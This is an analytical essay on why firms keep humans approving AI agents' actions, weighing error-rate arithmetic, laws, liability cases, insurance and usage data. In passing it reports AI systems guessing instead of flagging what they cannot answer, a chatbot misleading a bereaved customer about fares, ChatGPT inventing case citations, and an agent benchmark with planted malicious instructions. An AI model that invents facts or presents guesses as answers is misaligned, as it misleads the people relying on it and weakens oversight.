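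The difference between these two teams supports the reliability view, because people check the work where software cannot. But legal risk could also explain the difference, since a mistake about a patient's treatment carries more of it than a mistake in a copy of some code.

Pan and colleagues also asked respondents to rank five groups of challenges. Of the 29 who answered, 11 (38 per cent) put technical performance first, and one (3 per cent) put transparency and governance first, a group that includes who is liable for an agent's decisions. Technical performance also included speed and computing costs. Engineers naturally think about engineering problems, and lawyers at the same companies might reverse the order.

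Firms may not know their agents' failures well. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Many of them probably could not have stated a precise error rate. Their distrust may therefore come from not knowing *p* rather than from knowing that it is high. In that case, the reviewer's corrections also help the firm learn how often the agent errs, a benefit that the refund model leaves out.

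### Right on average and right every time

A firm can consider an AI system very accurate and still not trust it to work alone, because average accuracy does not show whether the system will get the same job right tomorrow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three close variants.

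Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and variants of the same question, their average fell to 86 per cent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to answer every question but did not do so reliably.

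Part of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with each answer. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two forms of inconsistency. A model may answer differently when it receives an identical prompt again, or when somebody changes a detail that should not matter. The travel company's agent might show the first by refusing a refund on Monday that it would have paid on Tuesday, and the second by treating two customers with the same illness differently because one doctor writes "unfit to fly" and the other "should not travel". Customers talk to each other, and a company can find two conflicting decisions harder to explain than a consistent mistake.

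The 86 per cent figure is not an estimate of how AI performs in an office. Kelly and colleagues dropped any question that all five earlier models answered correctly in all four attempts, which made the test harder. Each task was also a single exchange with no tools. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, which matters for reading a photographed doctor's note but hardly at all for a typed email.

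### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent takes many actions in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *sⁿ*.

| Reliability of each step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
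| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes only about 60 per cent of fifty-step tasks. This is a good reason for the short limits that Pan and colleagues found. Over four steps, the same agent succeeds 96 per cent of the time, and a person who checks the work at that point can stop an error from spoiling later steps.

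The travel company could be right to check every payment even if its agent got 99 per cent of its actions right. The agent takes four actions per refund, so it would get 3.9 per cent of refunds wrong. If *B* were zero, the company would break even on its reviewer at an error rate of one refund in 300, which is about a twelfth of that. To make her unnecessary, the agent would have to make no more than about one error in 1,200 actions.

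The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself, which is too pessimistic. An agent that types the wrong file name usually gets an error message and tries again. Suppose it makes an error in a share *e* of its steps, and notices and repairs a share *r* of those errors before they do harm. The chance of success becomes

*(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ*

With *e* at 1 per cent and 50 steps, an agent that repairs half of its errors succeeds 78 per cent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. (The formula ignores the extra steps that repairs take and the new errors they may introduce.)

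Whether errors are independent also matters. If they all fall in the same few tasks, perhaps because one customer in 100 sends an unreadable document that makes every step fail, the agent can get 99 per cent of its steps right and also complete 99 per cent of its tasks.

An agent needs feedback to repair its errors. It gets that feedback at once when code fails a test, but a refund sent to the wrong customer produces no error message, and the money has gone by the time the right customer complains. So an approval step just before a payment can be sensible even if the agent makes no more errors there than anywhere else. Suppose a reviewer at that point catches 60 per cent of the flawed cases in a fifty-step job. If the agent never repairs its own errors, she cuts the failure rate from 39.5 to about 16 per cent. If it already repairs nine in ten, she cuts the rate from 4.9 to 2 per cent, which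 prevents about an eighth as many failures.

Tests of whole tasks take into account any mistakes the agent corrects along the way. One such test, ShellBench, consists of 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5 per cent of them. Across all 12 models, 15.7 per cent of attempts failed at least one safety check. The test includes outdated records and, in some tasks, planted malicious instructions, so a firm with tidy files and a narrow job for its agent should expect better results. It would still need far better results than these before it could let such an agent handle customers' money unsupervised.

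### Guessing

An AI's gaps in knowledge do less harm if it flags the questions it cannot answer, because the firm can then send those cases to a person and let the rest through. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports how often models guess instead, using factual questions on a broad range of topics. Of the questions it could not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55 per cent. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

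How often a model guesses instead of passing a question to a person can matter more than its accuracy. Take two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 100, the first answers 59 wrongly and passes 41 to a person, while the second answers 4 wrongly and passes on 96. Among the answers that no person sees, about 6 per cent are wrong for the first model and 0.4 per cent for the second. A firm could reasonably have people check everything from the first model but handle only the questions that the second passes on.

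Frequent guessing is therefore partly a fault of particular models, and a firm can choose another one. It can do so without giving up much knowledge, since Gemini 4 Carbon led the same test overall when it came out. The questions also test what a model remembers, while a refund agent can look up the booking, so the 59 per cent figure does not show how often an agent would invent refund terms.

Models are also poor at predicting which kinds of work they will get wrong. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed models two examples of a type of visual question and asked how many of 100 new ones they would answer correctly. The models predicted about 84 on average, whether they had answered both examples correctly, only one or neither. A firm that asks its AI which documents need a human reader may therefore get a confident and useless answer.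 A separate model that scores each case, like the one the insurance team uses, may do better, but the firm has to check that too.

### Whether control loosens as models improve

If firms keep people because AI makes mistakes, they should need fewer people as AI makes fewer mistakes on their own tasks. But a model that is better overall can be worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, because it left out key facts more often. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an agent built around an old one, and some teams run both versions side by side for that reason. A firm that brings back its reviewer for a month after each upgrade therefore fits the reliability view.

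How quickly a firm should loosen control depends on how much evidence it can collect. The travel company would have to check about 900 refunds in a row and find no errors to be reasonably sure that its agent gets fewer than one in 300 wrong. An agent that got one in 300 wrong would process 900 without an error only 5 per cent of the time. The company handles 4,000 refunds a month, so the check takes about a week. The same standard requires three million error-free actions from the agent that might make a £10 million mistake once in a million actions, and no reviewer will check that many. So approval steps on common tasks with moderate losses should disappear first, and those that guard against rare disasters should last much longer. Firms would remove approval steps even more slowly if agents failed after passing internal tests.

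The prediction fails if a firm still reviews every case after its measured error rate has dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and stayed there for a year, with wages, losses and legal rules unchanged. On the refund figures, the review would then cost more than it saves, so the firm must be paying for something else or have misjudged its agent. The view would also be weakened if firms dropped their reviewers when accuracy had not improved, for example because a competitor had done so.

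Pan and colleagues suspect that human control could last as a deliberate design principle, not just a stopgap. Their data cannot settle this because they cover eight months of 2025, when the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Today's models are much stronger. If a repeat of the survey found that nearly half of deployed agents still stop within four steps, that would be some evidence against the reliability view, unless the agents had since taken on harder work.

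### Whether people stay where AI errs most

The reliability view also predicts that firms keep people on the tasks that AI gets wrong most often, which looks doubtful if taken literally. Models do very badly at some visual tasks, with counting accuracy ranging from 4.6 to 27.5 per cent on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception. They also struggle with long documents. About 33 per cent is among the highest scores on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over thousands of PDF pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Yet firms use AI freely for office work, which involves many long documents. They guard payments closely, even though sending a payment is one of the easiest things an agent can do once someone has settled the amount and the recipient.

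A defender of the view can reply that firms consider the expected loss from errors, not just the error rate. A misread report wastes an analyst's afternoon, but a misdirected payment may never be recovered. The error may also happen earlier, when the agent misreads an invoice, and the payment step is the last chance to catch it. This reply is sensible and fits the cases in which agents suggest actions and engineers carry them out. But it makes the view harder to test, because high losses and legal exposure usually occur together.

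A fair test would compare tasks with similar losses and legal exposure but different error rates. An insurer might use one agent for typed claims and another for handwritten ones, with the same average payout and the same rules. If the second agent misreads claims ten times as often as the first, the reliability view predicts that the insurer will keep human reviewers on handwritten claims longer than on typed ones. If people review both equally for years, or review only the typed ones, the insurer is keeping them for some reason other than the error rate. Comparing whole sectors gives a rougher version of the same test.

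## The view that firms keep people because someone must answer for the outcome

The obvious candidate for that other reason is the need for someone to blame. A company can sack an employee and a regulator can strike off a doctor, but neither can punish software. On this view, the approval step shows who will be blamed but reveals little about what the firm believes about the AI, because *B*, the benefit of having a named person decide, is enough to justify the cost of the reviewer.

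The view depends on whether firms would still benefit from having a person answer for the outcome if the AI made no errors. A law that requires a human to make the decision would apply even to a perfect AI. But a company whose AI never gave wrong advice would never owe damages for it.

### Laws that require a person

The best-known law of this type is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as a refused loan does. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises it. Where the firm relies on a contract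 or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in. (The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, Article 14.)

Having a person click to approve the software's output may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender had turned down an applicant after hearing from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender would not have one to give. A firm that keeps people to comply with Article 22 therefore needs people with the time and authority to disagree with the software, which costs more than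 having someone click to approve its output.

Article 22 applies unchanged for now, but the EU may soon loosen it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would have moved away from the general ban. The member states' first draft seemed to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A smaller change remained in the Council of the European Union's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), which would let a firm automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could also make it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In late November the Commission was still explaining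 its plans, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026).

If the smaller change passes, researchers will have a rare chance to test whether Article 22 is why some lenders pay loan officers to confirm their software's recommendations. Those lenders could drop the officers while their software, customers and losses stayed the same. If many did so within a year, Article 22 was probably why they had kept the officers.

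Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may automate most significant decisions if it tells people and lets them contest the result with a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the health data in the doctors' notes that the travel company's agent reads. Lawyers could argue about whether a £2,000 refund counts as a significant decision. A cautious lawyer might keep the click to avoid that argument, without having any opinion on how well the agent reads.

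Several American states require a clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows insurers to use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, with different wording.

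Under California's law, an insurer can let software approve a request for care, such as a knee scan, in seconds, but a clinician must decide any refusal. That requirement is enough to explain why an insurer would have clinicians work only on refusals, so an outsider can't infer from this pattern that the insurer trusts its AI to approve care but not to refuse it.

Lawyers, auditors and doctors work under rules that attach duties to a signature. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In Britain, when an audit firm reports on a company's accounts,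 a senior auditor must sign the report in her own name on the firm's behalf. A prescription usually needs a licensed prescriber. Since these rules are much older than AI agents, a firm that follows them is not passing judgement on its agent.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading the images. In its main trial it detected about 87 per cent of the patients whose disease was bad enough to refer. Its maker agreed to take on liability for the system's performance, so a clinic that used it knew who would answer for a missed case. This is what the blame view predicts, although the trial and the regulator's approval also gave clinics good reason to trust the device.

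### Liability for what an AI tells a customer

A firm may have to pay for what its AI does even where no statute requires a human in the loop. The clearest example involving a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and applied for the lower fare within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

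Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada owed $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

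The amount is small and the decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, but treats its decision as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's summary of the case, Sookman (2024) presents the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes hiring software that other firms buy. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, so it could be liable as their agent. She also warned that treating software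 differently from human decision-makers could gut discrimination law. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

These cases support the blame view less than they seem to. Air Canada would presumably have owed the same money if an employee had given the same wrong advice by telephone, so putting a person in the loop does not move liability away from the company. The person may catch the error, or her check may help the company show that it took reasonable care, but both benefits shrink as the AI improves.

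Suppose the travel company's reviewer misses 40 per cent of errors, and proof of human review would save the company £500 on each one she misses, because a court would accept that the company had been careful. If the agent gets 1 per cent of refunds wrong, this protection is worth 0.4 × 0.01 × £500, or £2 per refund. If the agent gets 0.1 per cent wrong, it is worth 20p, a small fraction of the £4 a review costs. In the refund model, all legal protection was included in *B* and treated as fixed. A fixed value is right for a statute like SB 1120, but protection against lawsuits over mistakes is worth less when the agent makes fewer of them. A manager who keeps a reviewer "because of liability" may therefore have serious doubts about the agent.

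### What insurers exclude and what they cover

A firm with good insurance has less to fear from a lawsuit, and until recently many firms had cover for AI without asking for it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary policies did not mention AI and so paid for losses it caused, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for AI.

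The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to a firm's products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives a definition of generative AI that includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it would apply to almost every AI agent used for office work.

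The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional firms and trustees, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). It applies to any use of AI, and to a firm's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from AI. S&P Global cites a Financial Times report that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability. In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers would use the ISO forms. *What construction companies should know*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, describes the broadest form as beginning to appear on policies.

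An insurance exclusion can make a human reviewer worth paying for even when nobody's opinion of the AI has changed. Suppose the travel company's agent also answers health questions, and one answer in 10,000 leads to an injury claim of £100,000. A reviewer costs £4 per answer and catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. With insurance, the company pays only the first £5,000 of each claim, so the reviewer would save it 0.6 × 0.0001 × £5,000, or 30p per answer, and it doesn't hire her. If the insurer then excludes these claims, the company pays the full £100,000, the reviewer saves it £6 per answer, and it hires her. An observer who saw the new approval step might easily think the agent had got worse.

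This works by raising *L*, the firm's loss from each error. An employee's signature alone may not restore the insurance coverage. The ISO exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" generative AI, and a draft written by AI still came from AI after an employee approves it. The firm could argue that the employee's decision caused the harm, and a record of careful review would support that argument. Lyons expects new disputes over how far the exclusions reach. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them.

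Insurance for AI agents gives approval a more definite role. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell American businesses a policy that pays out after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, producing inaccurate output, or acting "without required approval". For losses where an agent sends out money that the firm cannot recover, the policy lists manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures as causes.

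On that description, a company seems to benefit from having a written approval rule. If its rules require a person to approve refunds above £500 and the agent pays £2,000 without approval, the payment is an unapproved action. If the company had let the agent pay any amount, the same mistaken payment would have broken no rule. The company might still recover something, since inaccurate output is also on the list, but its claim would be harder to make. The policy may therefore encourage firms to keep approval rules whatever they think of their agents.

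Whether an insurer's refusal is a sign of distrust depends on what the insurer fears. Lyons gives two reasons for the exclusions: insurers have little loss history to work from, and one fault can produce thousands of claims at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass a whole run of defective goods before anyone noticed.

The second reason would apply even to AI that seldom fails. Imagine 1,000 firms that each have a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, their insurer expects ten claims and will almost never see more than 20. If all the firms use one model that fails for everybody at once, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing £1 billion. The average annual loss is £10 million in both cases, and each firm's AI is equally reliable, but only a very large insurer could accept the second risk. (If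 each firm had a reviewer who independently caught 60 per cent of failures, the £1 billion would fall to about £400 million. An insurer could thus reasonably demand approval steps that a single firm finds wasteful.)

Some of the risk also has nothing to do with agents making mistakes. A person who approves an agent's refunds, for example, cannot prevent a lawsuit over how a supplier trained its model. According to a Gallagher study described in Insurance Journal, AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and patent and copyright claims made up 23 per cent of the cases.

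Insurers also disagree with each other. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some, including CFC, are adding explicit cover for AI while others exclude it. Insurers similarly excluded hacking from ordinary policies at first, then covered it in separate ones. The comparison is imperfect because separate cyber policies already existed when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard forms. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites a report that found no equivalent standard AI product for building contractors.

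In a Gallagher survey cited by Insurance Business, one in five insurance professionals reported that clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, so the exclusions probably reflect some distrust, mainly of AI's worst failures and of insurers' own ability to price them. We could learn more from prices than from refusals to cover AI. If an insurer charged one company £10,000 a year more than another because the first company's agent paid refunds without approval, the difference would show how much the insurer thought the approval step was worth.

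### Blame inside the firm

A company that has to pay a customer still has to decide which employee was at fault. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and press coverage focused on their errors.

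The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, partly fits the same description. American investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged neither Uber nor the people who designed the system, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, because she could have braked.

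The travel company's reviewer is in a milder version of this position. She did not choose the agent and cannot change how it reads doctors' notes, but her name is on every payment. This may suit the manager who bought the agent. If the manager removes the approval step and the agent then pays out £50,000 in error, colleagues will ask who removed it rather than who clicked "approve". The reviews protect the manager at the company's expense, so the manager may keep a reviewer who costs the company more than she saves it. Keeping her would then reflect the manager's preference rather than the firm's.

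This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it applies in offices. Elish studied well-known accidents, in which reporters and investigators were looking for someone to blame. An office error such as a mistaken refund usually gets less attention.

### What executives give as the reason

Business people often name liability first when asked what limits AI's autonomy. In G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, a report based on 303 interviews, 54 per cent of respondents named risk and liability as the main constraint, 40 per cent named a mixture of risk and capability, and only 5 per cent named technical capability alone. Seventy-seven per cent said that in sensitive work AI should only assist, with a person approving the result. In Zapier's survey, regulation and compliance were the most common reason for requiring approval.

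The 54 per cent figure is uncertain. The interviewees answered in their own words and G2 used AI to sort the transcripts, and elsewhere in the same report the share naming risk and liability as the primary boundary is 66 per cent. G2 also advises software companies to sell approval features based on these results. A bigger problem is that "risk and liability" covers both the fear of a lawsuit and the fear of a mistake. Sixty-eight per cent of the interviewees reported frequent unreliable output that people had to review or undo, and 93 per cent described failures they had seen themselves, so many of those who named liability must also have seen AI go wrong.

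Finance chiefs connect human oversight to accuracy, at least when asked about accuracy. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* reports a survey of 100 chief financial officers at mid-sized companies, carried out for the technology company Maximor. Two-thirds called human oversight extremely or very critical to ensuring accuracy, and 86 per cent said their teams had met inaccurate or invented data. Yet 55 per cent mostly or completely trusted AI to deliver accurate data. At least a fifth of these executives must therefore largely trust the AI and still consider human oversight very important. Some of them may be thinking of who signs the accounts, but people can also want a second check on figures they trust.

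The engineers whom Pan and colleagues surveyed gave almost the opposite answer from G2's interviewees, which suggests that people name the part of the problem they deal with in their own work.

### When legal risk follows real risk

A defender of the reliability view can accept most of this evidence and reply that liability usually exists because something can go wrong. A well-known formula in American negligence law connects the two. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size, and concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

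For an approval step, this calculation is nearly the same as the travel company's. Leaving out the reviewer is careless if *h*, the cost of her review, is less than *c·p·L*, the loss she would prevent. The main difference is that a court counts the customer's losses as well as the company's, so liability makes a firm take some account of harm to others. A company worried about such a lawsuit has to estimate its agent's error rate as carefully as one worried only about its own losses. If the agent improves enough, both the legal and the practical case for the reviewer weaken.

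The reply works well for negligence and fairly well for insurance, where a record of few losses should eventually bring cheaper cover. It works less well for statutes. SB 1120 and Article 22 follow real risk in that they apply to decisions that can seriously harm people, but neither relaxes its requirements as error rates fall. If an insurer's AI made a tenth as many mistakes next year, a clinician in California would still have to decide every refusal on medical grounds. Her presence is evidence of what the state's legislators thought of such systems in 2024, and the insurer may trust its AI much more or much less than they did.

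## The view that firms are more cautious than the technology warrants

Firms that use an AI system can misjudge how good it is, as legislators can. A company may keep a human reviewer because it has an outdated or exaggerated idea of the system's error rate, or because nobody has asked whether the reviewer is still needed. If so, the approval step is mainly evidence of how slowly companies change.

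This kind of mistake can be expensive. Suppose the travel company's agent gets 0.1 per cent of refunds wrong, but the company still believes last year's figure of 1 per cent and so reviews every refund. Suppose also that *B*, the benefit of having a named person decide, is zero. Each £4 review then saves £1.20 on average, so the company loses £2.80 per refund, or £11,200 a month on 4,000 refunds.

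Correcting the mistake costs money too, because the company has to rewrite the procedure, satisfy the auditors and find the reviewer other work. If that comes to £50,000, the company recovers it in under five months. A smaller rival with 200 refunds a month would save only £560 a month and take more than seven years to recover the same cost, so leaving its approval step alone is a sensible business decision even though the step is out of date.

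### Habit and resistance inside firms

Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have bought AI tools but have not worked out what to do next. For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed people at 58 American companies that were its customers. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. An operations director in hotel services, quoted in AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), pointed out that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done. An employee who sees that an approval step is pointless usually can't remove it.

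Some of the 58 companies that Anthropic interviewed, including a law firm, built automation that worked but shelved it or went back to manual processes after employees objected, according to *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. These cases fit the excess-caution view well, since the software worked and no law prevented its use. But the employees may have known about errors that their managers had missed, or been protecting their jobs.

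The interviewees' other complaints are harder to interpret. AI Founders gives a count of the obstacles they mentioned, which the technology site The Decoder took from Anthropic's chart. The most common was having too much AI output to check, with 49 mentions, followed by employee resistance with 43 and the need for expert review and testing with 42. Regulation had only four mentions, which is surprisingly few given that two-thirds of the executives in Zapier's survey cited compliance as a reason for requiring approval. However, a rule can require approval without anyone seeing it as an obstacle.

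About 5 per cent of the AI uses in Anthropic's sample had produced no business value because checking took up all the time that the AI saved. Those companies may have checked too much, or the AI's work may have been poor enough to need that much checking. The sample can't show how common this is, because Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*.

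### Anthropic's measurements of autonomy

Usage records avoid some of the problems with interviews. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is the public application programming interface (API), through which companies connect Claude to their own software. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action such as editing a file or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link the actions into whole jobs. The second source is Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, where they could follow entire sessions, but only for one product that people use overwhelmingly to write software.

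| What Anthropic measured | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a human apparently involved in some way | API | 73% |
| Actions by agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | API | 80% |
| Actions that appeared irreversible | API | 0.8% |
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | Claude Code | About 20% among new users, over 40% among users with 750 sessions |
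| Turns in which the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% among new users, about 9% among experienced ones |

A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. Experienced users gave up approvals but stepped in more often, so many of them had evidently moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

Anthropic concluded from the study that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more freedom than users give them. It based this partly on how long turns lasted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that figure hardly changed. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic argues that better models alone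 would have produced jumps, so users were probably giving existing models freedom they could already have handled.

The company's own staff also seemed to benefit from intervening less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Finally, Anthropic compared its data with a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes.

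### How strong the overhang argument is

The METR comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly admits. It compares the five hours a person would need with the 42 minutes the software ran. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the gap disappears. METR's figure also allows the model to fail half the time, so it is of little use to the travel company, which breaks even on its reviewer at one error in 300.

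Steady growth in the longest turns is better evidence, but Anthropic mentions that it could also come from more ambitious projects and improvements to the product. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling, so changes in who uses the product can affect the figure. The results from Anthropic's staff fit the reliability view at least as well as the overhang argument. If a tool starts succeeding twice as often and people intervene less, they may be adjusting their trust at the right speed.

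In the API figures, people were involved in 73 per cent of actions and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. This doesn't prove that firms are too cautious, because agents may take few irreversible actions only because firms don't let them take more. If the travel company's agent drafts refunds and an employee sends the money, the agent's record contains no irreversible actions.

Counting individual actions also gives long programming jobs much more weight than short jobs, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. If an agent takes four actions to pay a refund, the last of them irreversible, and then makes 121 reversible edits to some code, only 0.8 per cent of its actions (one in 125) are irreversible, even though one of its two jobs ended with one.

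The 73 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Claude did the classifying, and when the researchers checked its work, they found it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figure as an upper bound. But they could not see reviews that happened later in a customer's own systems. "Involved in some way" is also a much looser standard than having to approve an action before it takes effect.

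Another Anthropic report had made firms look far less cautious. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports its finding that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude through the API involved automation, often with a task fully delegated. The travel company could count towards both figures, because it delegates the whole job of drafting a decision but still has an employee approve it.

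One result in the study suggests that human involvement depends on convenience as well as risk. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. If so, some firms are probably checking easy work closely because they can and giving harder work less attention, and the view that firms are too cautious would be right only about the easy work.

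The Claude Code figures cover individual users, most of them writing software, and don't show whether their employers have changed policy on matters such as refunds. The rise in automatic approval could also have happened without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 new users let the agent run freely and 80 approve each action. If 50 of the 80 give up on the product and everyone else stays, the share who let it run freely doubles to 40 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) confirms that approving each action was the default, so some new users who looked cautious had probably just never opened the settings.

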